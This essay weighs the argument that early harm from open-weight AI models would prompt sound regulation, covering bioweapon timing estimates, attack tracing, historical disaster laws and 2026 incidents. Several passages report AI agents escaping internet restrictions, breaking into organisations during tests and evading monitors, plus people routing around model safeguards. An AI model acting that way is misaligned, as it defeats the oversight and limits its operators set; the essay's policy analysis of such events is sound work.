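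Some proposals would lose even less political support. One is the Manhattan Institute's plan to trade antitrust protection for open releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make developing safer American open-weight models a national priority. Companies that signed the July letter could support either plan. Neither would stop a criminal from choosing a less safe model, but both would give businesses that want to download a model a better alternative to the Chinese ones.

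### Whether closed laboratories should come first

Alexander wants to save political support for problems that will come without warning, above all superintelligence. A campaign that could use that support already exists. Four days after the July letter, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that the companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development, and more than 1,300 people signed the letter, Truthout reports.

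*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on LessWrong in November 2026 by a user called danielms, put the same priority more bluntly. Danielms argued that the greatest current danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. According to the post, current open models cannot do this because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work by themselves for long enough. Smaller laboratories using them would also lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The closed laboratories' internal models are far ahead, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. Danielms therefore considers the urgent task to be stopping frontier development by law, which does not require a ban on open weights.

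danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and discloses this at the start. The argument does not depend on trusting the author, though, and it supports Alexander's priorities without assuming that anyone will learn from harm. Its main limitation is that it concerns only loss of control. A model far too weak to build its own successor might still help someone make a virus.

A law that stopped only the closed laboratories would also not work for long. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped tomorrow, open developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai might match their best public models in about half a year. They might take longer, since some of their progress may depend on distilling newer closed models. Once they caught up, they would be at the frontier, and a law against frontier development would have to apply to them too, even if it left all weaker open models alone.

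Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which danielms cites as the kind of law needed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Advocates who give up on restricting open weights to seek a halt at the closed laboratories may therefore be replacing one very difficult campaign with another.

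They also may not have to choose. Alexander treats political support as a fixed sum, but a single bill could require tests of every powerful model and set limits on self-improvement. A legislator who has voted for one AI law may be more willing to vote for the next, or may feel that the problem is solved, and Alexander offers no evidence either way.

### People who did not agree to bear the cost

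Alexander concedes that it "sounds callous to accept risks like billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths". The moral objection is that other people would bear those risks. A patient whose operation is cancelled because ransomware has locked the hospital's computers never agreed to be harmed in order to persuade legislators, and neither did an office worker who opens an envelope of anthrax.

His reply is that prevention would fail, so these people would suffer anyway. If he is right, he is not letting people be harmed for the sake of a lesson, and nobody has a duty to fight a campaign that cannot be won. But the reply works only if prevention is certain to fail. Suppose a testing rule had a one-in-five chance of passing and would prevent 50 deaths if passed. Giving up on it would lead to ten more deaths on average. Advocates might still be justified in giving up if their effort would save more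 people elsewhere, but they could no longer say that their choice made no difference.

Governments cannot use this reply. An advocate can honestly say that he lacks the votes, but a senator can vote and a commerce secretary can sign an order. An official who could prevent the harm but waits because he expects it to lead to better rules is using the first victims to get them. Alexander's argument is advice to campaigners and gives officials no good reason to wait.

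Lack of consent does not settle the question by itself. Governments allow cars and new medicines knowing that some people will die, without asking everyone at risk first. They usually defend this by saying that the people at risk also benefit and can vote on the rules. This defence is weaker for open weights, because someone in Kenya may benefit from a free model but has no vote in Washington or Beijing, where the decisions about releasing the strongest models are made.

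Restrictions also hurt people who did not agree to them, such as defenders who lose a tool they need during an attack. But for most users, a delay of some months is a much smaller loss than a death, and easier to remedy. Someone who favours waiting could reduce the unfairness by supporting better security for hospitals and compensation for victims in the meantime, though Alexander proposes neither.

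The objection is strongest against people who welcome releases because of the harm, since the benefit they hope for comes only if someone is hurt. They would have to explain why a public demonstration on a test network would not be enough. Their best answer is Mowshowitz's pessimism about what it takes to make governments act, but it seems wrong for patients to suffer because politicians are slow.

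## Whether a warning would come early enough and be recognised

Alexander's plan works only if a warning event happens and the resulting laws are passed before anyone publishes the first open-weight model capable of causing a catastrophe. Early harm from hacking is very likely, and most victims eventually notice. Biological attacks are so rare that a warning might not come in time, and investigators might not recognise it if it did.

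### How likely a biological warning is

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander doesn't say how long AI would take to go from making biological attacks twice as effective to making them 1,000 times as effective. Suppose the multiplier doubles every four months. Going from 2 to 1,000 would then take about nine doublings, or three years. Suppose also that people attempt AI-assisted attacks at random times, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of at least one attempt in t years is then 1 − e^(−rt). Over three years, that is 78% if attempts average one every two years and 26% if they average one every ten.

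Some of those attempts would come too late to help. If a new rule takes 18 months to pass and take effect, only an attempt in the first 18 months can produce a rule before open models reach the 1,000-fold level. The last two columns of the table give the chance of at least one attempt early enough.

| Time from attack to working rule | Useful window | One attempt every two years | One attempt every ten years |
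|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 78% | 26% |
| 3 months | 33 months | 75% | 24% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 53% | 14% |
| 30 months | 6 months | 22% | 5% |

Nobody has measured the attempt rate or the doubling time, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that faster lawmaking helps only a little when attempts are rare and that slower progress in AI would help more. If each doubling took eight months, a rule that needed 18 months would leave a useful window of four and a half years, and the chances would rise to 89% and 36%. If each doubling took two months, the rule would always come too late.

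The European Commission had to wait about two years after the AI Act passed before it could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so assuming eighteen months is not pessimistic. The quick suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a poor guide to open-weight models because one American company still held all of its weights.

Alexander's first reply to the problem of rare attempts is that AI will probably make them more frequent. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some support, arguing that stronger open models spread the necessary knowledge to more people and increase the harm one person can do. But more frequent attempts would help less than he suggests, because most of the extra ones would come late. Suppose the rate starts at one every ten years and doubles each year instead of staying constant. The chance of an attempt within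 the three years rises from 26% to 64%, but the chance of one in the first 18 months rises only from 14% to 23%.

Foiled plots make an early warning somewhat more likely. Alexander points out that Wikipedia's list of attacks leaves out would-be attackers whom police caught before they released anything. A foiled plot could alarm a government without killing anyone, if the police found out what part AI had played.

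A warning might also encourage imitators. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), Greenblatt suggests that heavy media coverage of a few early incidents could make AI-assisted bioterrorism a familiar idea and lead to many more attempts, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. If so, the publicity that prompted legislators to respond would also leave them less time to act.

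### Why deaths may not rise gradually

Even if AI gets better at biology smoothly, the number of deaths may stay at zero for a long time and then jump. Making a biological weapon takes several steps, and failure at any one of them stops the attack. Suppose there are five steps and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50%, the novice completes all five about 3% of the time. That is more than 3,000 times as often, but ten separate attempts would still probably all fail. If AI then raises the chance at each step to 90%, most attempts succeed.

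A thousandfold increase in effectiveness could therefore happen without one successful attack. In the randomised trial of novices described earlier, very few people finished the main sequence with or without AI, which is at least consistent with the early part of such a curve. Failed attempts could still serve as warnings, but someone who fails at home and gives up is unlikely to tell the police.

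Greenblatt estimates the danger of releasing open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, compared with keeping such models closed behind good safeguards. He expects release to cause around 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. That average corresponds to roughly one such pandemic every 300 years. In almost every year there would be no deaths from this cause, and the first attack that anyone noticed might be the pandemic.

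Alexander's example of an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one applies to poisons and bacteria that do not spread from person to person. An amateur would probably find these easier to use than a pandemic virus, which is a good reason to expect some small attacks first. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible has little reason to start with a small attack by mail.

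Capability can also jump. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may create abilities that do not show up when testers examine either alone. Better instructions or further training can also draw new abilities out of a model that is already public. An attacker might therefore gain several doublings' worth of help in a few weeks.

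Despite this, Greenblatt would not campaign against the releases he describes. Like Alexander, he thinks a fight with supporters of open weights would be politically damaging, but his reasoning doesn't rely on an early warning. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce it by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He would not campaign for the releases either, because they would bring "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also wants developers to remove virology from the training data and to support better screening of DNA orders.

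Alexander's advice to campaigners could therefore be right even if his view of timing is wrong, but that would depend on how useful open weights are for safety research, which is also disputed. A commenter on Greenblatt's post found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, and said they mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new biological weapons.

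### Whether a hacking alarm would cover biology

Alexander's second reply, that hacking alone will raise the alarm, is his best answer to the timing problem because it doesn't depend on the rate of biological attempts. In the least favourable 18-month case above, the chance of a useful biological warning was 14%. If hacking also had an even chance of leading to rules covering biology in time, the chance of getting the warning, the rules or both would be 57%.

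The chance may be less than even, because the American testing programme covers only hacking. The general ban that Alexander predicts would also cover biology, but more money for hospital computer security would not.

A rule that blocked only models with high hacking scores would fall somewhere between the two. The models that are best at hacking are usually the most capable overall, so the rule would probably also block many that could help with biology. It would miss a model built specifically for biology that could hardly write code. Legislators could close most of this gap with little extra effort by requiring biological tests in any law they passed after a hacking disaster, but someone would need to have prepared those tests beforehand.

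### Tracing an attack to an open model

Before investigators can look for an open model, they have to recognise that an attack has taken place, which is difficult with some diseases. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A letter containing anthrax is unmistakably an attack, but two deaths from one today would not suggest that the sender had used AI, because the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States without any help from a language model.

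If the model ran on the attacker's own computer, police would need to seize that computer or get a confession. The LameHug malware of 2025 left a trail because it used a hosted model, which a careful attacker would avoid. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified in many stages across several countries, so even a recovered copy may be hard to trace to the company that first released it.

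Research on AI forensics helps only a little, since much of it is about why an AI system misbehaved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists possible causes such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions in the text a model reads. An investigator with full access to a system can compare its weights with a trusted copy or look for the training examples behind a particular behaviour, though the paper treats such findings as clues, not proof. An investigator without access has to work from the system's outputs. Open weights would have one advantage here, because police who seized an attacker's computer could compare the model on it with the published original and see whether anybody had changed it.

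AI agents may leave more evidence than a chatbot does, though investigators still need access to the machine they ran on. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (2026) studies the agent program OpenClaw as a source of evidence, and cites earlier work that found useful forensic analysis is possible when several agents work together.

Developers can also try to mark their models so that others can recognise text the models produce or identify altered copies. Tse and colleagues say that both kinds of mark are harder to maintain in open models than in closed ones. Users can remove marks by training the model further or editing its weights.

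Incident reporting does not solve the problem, because it begins only once someone suspects AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) collects the definitions in use. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development or use of an AI system caused harm, and the AI Incident Database requires that an AI system be "implicated". If a poisoner learned the method from a private model, the police would record the poisoning with no link to AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds gaps between how organisations define, monitor and report incidents, and proposes a common reporting template, but a template will not help when nobody knows that AI was involved.

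The EU's duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness, because the developer of an open model can report only what it hears about. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that broke their rules, suggests as one possible reading of the law that the duty does not cover the people who operate such systems. The study also shows that closed developers can miss incidents on their own computers. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents.

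Poor tracing matters less for hacking than for biology, because police investigating thousands of hacks will eventually seize some computers with open models on them, while there may be only one biological attack to learn from. If investigators recognised half of all AI-assisted attempts, the chances of a useful warning in the 18-month case would fall from 53% to 31%, and from 14% to 7%.

### What Anthropic could see on its own service

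On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported. The company described five cases. It did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

One case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to vaccines, but the experiments were planned for a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through American servers and used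 a service that keeps no record of what customers ask.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and tested the change with prompts that Claude normally refuses. The test failed if any of those prompts reached Claude.

In the other cases, the filters were less decisive. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filters let this through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unhindered. When Anthropic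 searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic could find these cases because the requests passed through its computers, as CBS News pointed out in October. If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, no company would have had anything to investigate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making that point, and outsiders cannot check cases reported without names. But the account is more believable because it includes the operator's return and switch to other models, which do not make Anthropic's safeguards look good.

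The disclosure could itself serve as an early warning that requires no victims. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers of open models to study abuse of comparable closed services. Governments could respond to such evidence years before anyone dies, which would greatly help Alexander's argument. The weakness of disclosure is that the people making the most worrying requests are the most likely to move to a model that nobody monitors.

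It is also much more ambiguous than the warning Alexander imagines. Anthropic's staff could read the messages but still could not tell whether the scientists were working on medicines or weapons. An expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) feared that AI could let dangerous people "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, responded that only trusted researchers should have access to AI that can do such work. A company can restrict access to its own service, but not to weights it has already published.

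### Models already in circulation

Even if a warning came, investigators traced it correctly, and a strict law followed, the law would apply only to future releases. Another case in Anthropic's report shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on the customer's own computers with a local model, presumably an open-weight one, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

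In the 18-month illustration, the last attack that could lead to a rule in time would happen when open models made attacks about 44 times as effective. By the time the rule took effect, open models would be close to the 1,000-fold level, and the public would still have every model published up to then, including some far more dangerous than the one behind the warning. Because people can improve models after release, a rule that took effect just before models reached that level might still be too late.

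Closed models give some advance notice because, by Alexander's estimate, they are about six months ahead of open ones. But a government that waited until a closed model was clearly capable of helping to cause a catastrophe would have six months to impose restrictions that take 18. It would need to start a year before any model reached that level. The case for restriction would then rest on a forecast, and Alexander expects the public to reject that kind of argument.

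*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, predicts that developers would not hold back voluntarily after a warning while a law was on its way. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so a greater fear of disaster does not change the choice between going first and going second. A developer that thought its own system safer than its rival's might even speed up. In the model, a warning helps only if it is severe enough to bring in outside penalties, such as liability. The prediction applies less well to open-weight developers, who compete for users and reputation in a market with room for several winners. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for 11 days without any law requiring it.

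Some measures also become less effective if governments wait. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread, even though officials know less at that stage. The comparison fits open weights well, except that released files don't die out as an epidemic can. The security company Mindgard, which got round the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, told CBS News that it had reported the problem to Moonshot and received no reply. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

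A late warning would matter less if defenders had much stronger AI than attackers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argues this in an exchange quoted in the February 2026 post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He thinks a small laboratory might release an open-weight model in 2028 that is as good as the best closed model of early 2027. By then, he expects governments to have vast numbers of superintelligent systems, which would probably discover any terrorists who used the open model to build a biological weapon.

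The post's author objects that this would require surveillance of private computers worldwide, which no country could impose alone and many people would find intolerable. The timing is also doubtful, because AI models already show early signs of being able to help with biological weapons, and the superintelligent defenders do not exist. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in his answer.

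## Whether harm leads to regulation, and whether that regulation is good

Even a timely warning that clearly involved an open model would help only if governments responded sensibly. Alexander thinks 9/11, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in show that governments act once harm has happened. Political scientists' research since the 1980s on how governments respond to disasters supports only part of his claim. Disasters usually get politicians' attention, but they lead to new laws much less reliably, and some of those laws have little to do with what went wrong.

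### What would make a law better

Four tests seem reasonable for a law on open weights. It should address what caused the harm, be enforceable against developers and users abroad, and impose a burden proportionate to the danger. It should also preserve harmless benefits, such as a hospital's ability to keep patient records on its own machines.

If a gang used an open model to attack hospitals and Congress responded by banning all open-weight models, the law would do badly on most of these tests. It would address part of the cause but leave the hospitals' old software unchanged. It would not bind a Chinese developer, and it would take small, harmless models away from businesses. A law that required testing before release for only the most capable models would be more proportionate and preserve more of the benefits, but without China's agreement it would be just as hard to enforce across borders.

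### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for something, such as a crisis or disaster, that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory, which divides policymaking into three streams: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics (including who holds power, what interest groups want and the public mood). Policy can change when the three come together in a "window of opportunity".

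Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a solution may have to be ready before a problem gets attention. Politicians often move on to another subject before anyone can work out the options from scratch. Most opportunities to change policy pass without a major change.

Thomas Birkland, a co-author of *During Disaster*, made Kingdon's idea precise enough to measure. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much influence an event will have.

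Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field and can lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups try to widen the issue, but others try to contain it.

An AI-assisted anthrax mailing would fit Birkland's definition well if investigators found out about the AI. A steady rise in fraud or ransomware would not, because people would learn of it gradually from statistics. DeLeo and colleagues put most disease outbreaks in this slower category, although a fast one, such as Ebola in 2014, can affect politics much like a sudden disaster. Much of the early harm from open models may also be gradual, though an attack that shut down hundreds of hospitals in one morning would be an exception.

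DeLeo and colleagues cite research showing that a window for policy change usually opens after similar experiences accumulate, sometimes including those of neighbouring places, rather than after a single event. This makes Alexander's prediction that two anthrax deaths would lead the government to "ban everything" look too confident. The research fits better with his expectation about hacking, since criminals attack repeatedly.

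Attention can also fail to produce a law when an issue is very divisive, because each side uses the publicity to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which dominate public debate but do not often change policy. Open weights are already divisive. After an attack on hospitals, supporters could blame poor security and ask for better open models for defenders, while opponents could ask for a ban.

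Even a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything. Many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes, without any review of whether those programmes work. A law that gave hospitals more money for computer security but set no rules for models would fit that pattern.

### Four disasters and what followed

| Disaster | Harm | Time until the main response | Was a proposal ready? | Did the response address the cause? |
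|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 107 deaths | About 8 months | Yes, a bill first introduced in 1933 | Yes |
| Thalidomide, around 1960 | Over 10,000 birth defects worldwide, 17 in the US | About 11 months after the first public warning | Yes, but mainly about prices and marketing | Partly |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths and 17 other illnesses | Weeks for one law, about 8 months for another | Partly, since rules on transfers existed | Doubtful |
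| Covid-19 | Over 2 million deaths by early 2021 | Over 6 years for the US policy on risky research | Partly, since earlier policies existed | Unknown |

The first case is the most favourable to Alexander. A bill to replace America's weak 1906 drug law had stalled in Congress after 1933, according to a history by the FDA, the US drug regulator. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a popular medicine in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and no law required safety tests. The mixture killed people, many of them children.

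*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency could not have acted. The new law, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. According to another FDA history, public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and reshaped its drug provisions to prevent a repeat.

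Two details make the case less encouraging for open weights. Some 239 inspectors and chemists, with helpers, recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of elixir the company had made, but nobody could recall a published model that way. Earlier injuries from another new drug, dinitrophenol, had also not been enough to get the bill passed. The FDA's commissioner complained at the time that dinitrophenol had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so.

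The 1938 law later helped prevent a much larger disaster. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. In November 1961 a German paediatrician publicly linked the drug to severe birth defects.

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959. His main concerns were high prices and misleading advertising, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says that in July 1962 he told the press about thalidomide to revive his bill, which was losing support. He then reintroduced it with safety provisions the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2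 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

Part of the 1962 law addressed what had gone wrong in the United States. Thalidomide's manufacturer had given 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors as part of a barely regulated trial, and around 20,000 patients had taken them. The new law required trials to have proper plans, proper records and patients' informed consent. It also required proof that a drug worked, although the public was angry that thalidomide was unsafe, and the drug did work as a sedative.

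That rule may have been a good one, but it shows how sponsors can use a prepared bill to get their other aims into law. It may also have kept useful drugs off the market. New drug approvals fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade, Tantibanchachai reports, though some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless, and the law may not have caused the whole fall. The FDA made a more proportionate decision in 1998, when it let a company sell thalidomide for a complication of leprosy on condition that doctors and patients registered and that women took pregnancy tests and used contraception. The closest equivalent for AI is vetted access, which a developer can offer only while it still controls the weights.

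### Anthrax and Covid-19

The anthrax letters are close to the attack that Alexander imagines. Cleaning the contaminated offices cost over $23 million, according to *Bioterrorism*, an official history by the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress acted quickly. According to Brickley's *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists*, the USA PATRIOT Act became law within weeks of 9/11 and added new crimes to the existing ban on biological weapons. A second law followed about seven months later. Earlier rules had covered only transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories, but the new rules also covered possession and use.

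This speed is poor evidence of how a government would react to a few anthrax deaths alone, because the letters arrived just after the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress let research on dangerous pathogens continue but regulated who could hold them.

The new rules may not have addressed the cause either. In 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins had carried out the attacks alone. He was a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, according to an earlier department statement. Limits on who may possess anthrax do much less to stop someone whose job involves working with it. Congress had passed both laws years before investigators focused on his laboratory.

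The controls also had drawbacks. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that such rules could hinder research on treatments and vaccines, leaving society more vulnerable. The government took about ten years to make the rules more proportionate. In 2012 it shortened the list of controlled pathogens and set stricter security standards for the most dangerous ones.

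An earlier pathogen law better supports the view that a warning can lead to regulation even if nobody is harmed. In the 1990s a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. According to the official history, this case led to the 1996 rules on transferring pathogens. But Congress put those rules in a general antiterrorism law the year after the Oklahoma City bombing. Alarm about a larger attack of another kind seems to have helped both sets of controls. This somewhat supports Alexander's hope that a hacking disaster would also lead to rules on biology, at least if somebody has those rules ready.

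Governments closed schools and borders within weeks when Covid-19 hit, which supports Alexander on how they respond to an emergency, but the pandemic supports him much less on how they prevent the next one. In 2021, DeLeo and colleagues found that it had profoundly affected Congress's agenda but had not yet led to much learning about similar hazards. American policy on risky laboratory work took five more years.

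In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions on "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. The White House missed its own deadline for the policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed the drafts for the government, said there was no practical reason for the delay (Reason, 2025). The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and NIH announced it eight days later in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

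A new US policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions receiving federal money must check all their life sciences research, including projects nobody considers risky, and can lose funding for up to five years if they break the rules. The policy depends less than earlier ones on a fixed list of pathogens, so it can cover a new danger without an amendment.

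It does not stop a foreign government or a private company from paying for the same experiments. Nobody can say whether it addresses the cause of Covid-19, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. If investigators suspected, but could not prove, that an attack had involved an open model, a similar dispute might last just as long.

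### Disasters that changed little

People remember the disasters that led to laws, which is partly why these cases make it look as if disasters usually do. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly hold that regulation follows tragedies or scandals. Testing that idea also requires counting the disasters that changed little.

Birkland's book *After Disaster* compares the 1989 wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The wreck ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up oil spills, according to a publisher's description of Birkland's argument. The meltdown had less concrete results. Its effects were harder to see, and politicians were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

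Open weights are more like nuclear power than oil spills in this respect. The debate is polarised, and much of the harm from hacking, such as stolen records, is hard to photograph. Deaths and cancelled surgeries would be more visible. The accident that ended the oil-spill deadlock also had an obvious cause, whereas a cyberattack has several, including the model, the criminals and the victim's old software.

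### The laws on sexual images

Open image generators are the closest available test of the early-misuse argument, because misuse was widespread and governments eventually passed laws. These laws mainly restrict how people use the models.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Websites that host users' content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law places no duties on developers of image generators. It came nearly three years after the release of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model, and about five years after a Telegram bot made it easy to produce such fakes in bulk.

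Britain has gone further with a law passed in 2025 that makes it an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The separate offence that the government proposed in February 2025 covers tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Under such a law, police could arrest someone for passing on an image model fine-tuned for that purpose, but the company that published the original general-purpose model would not be committing the offence.

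The European Union's bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. They are part of the AI Act, whose other prohibitions cover both supplying and using an AI system, so the new bans may affect companies that sell apps for "undressing" people in photographs, and perhaps some model developers. Restricting suppliers would not stop someone who already has an image generator on a laptop. The bans are too recent to have produced evidence about enforcement.

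None of these laws appears to forbid the release of a general-purpose image model. They do fairly well on two of the four tests, because they are proportionate and leave artists and businesses free to use open models. They address the acts that hurt victims but do little to make the images harder to produce. Enforcement across borders is mixed. A website in the United States must delete an image wherever the uploader lives, but police may never identify the uploader.

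The image laws are evidence against Alexander's prediction of a panicked ban. Years of harm to real people led to narrow laws, and the models remained available. His defenders could reply that fake images, unlike a biological attack, do not make whole populations fear for their safety. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that harm leads to a ban only if the public is also frightened and politicians see no narrower remedy.

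### The response to the incidents of 2026

Several important measures were already under way when the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026.

| Measure | Had it begun before the break-in? | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York safety laws | Yes, both states had passed them | They cover models above a computing threshold, open or closed |
| Federal testing programme | Yes, President Trump ordered it in June | Officials have reportedly exempted open models |
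| FRONTIER Act | Probably, since it builds on the state laws | It has no exemption but is not yet law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | It exempts companies that only publish weights |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | None |
| White House accord | No | None known, and it is voluntary |

The clearest effect of the incidents was that companies paused some of their training. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These were serious steps, but they were voluntary and the companies can reverse them.

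The AI Kill Switch Act is also fairly clearly linked to the Hugging Face incident. In a statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, cites the incident as an example of a model that had "gone rogue". Lieu also mentions the weak safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the break-in was not his only reason. The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day, but Mowshowitz describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. Its sponsors could hardly have written such a complex bill in the few days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

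The White House accord of 29 September is harder to attribute, because it followed both the summer's incidents and Dario Amodei's public call on 12 September to slow frontier development. Six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it in court.

Congress does not seem to have passed either bill by early December. That is weak evidence against Alexander, since fewer than five months had gone by and the 1938 drug law took eight months. But the reaction so far looks little like the panic he describes. When Sam Altman visited Washington soon after the break-in, reporters asked whether it had come up in his meetings, and he answered "not really". Mowshowitz quotes a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently discussed with AI labs how American open models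 could catch up with China's. Part of the government was therefore trying to get more open models released.

People who already had firm views mostly kept them. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the debate to the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. He thought many of the risks that motivated the bill had since become real, but people were still using the same rhetoric. This pattern fits the research on divisive subjects better than Alexander's theory that a disaster changes what the public will accept.

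The incidents were also a poor test of whether harm leads to limits on open weights, because closed models caused them. If anything, supporters of open models gained a new argument from the investigation at Hugging Face, where staff used an open model to analyse the attack. Governments tend to respond to the apparent cause of a disaster, which in this case was a closed laboratory's poor control of its own agents.

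### A panicked ban or heavy surveillance

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander says there is "no plausible outcome" in which biological attacks wipe out whole towns every week while the government does nothing. He is surely right. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy and is quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly says the American national security establishment would never let every private individual pose the kind of threat that only states pose now. But both describe what happens once the danger is extreme, and Alexander's argument also requires governments to act while it is still small.

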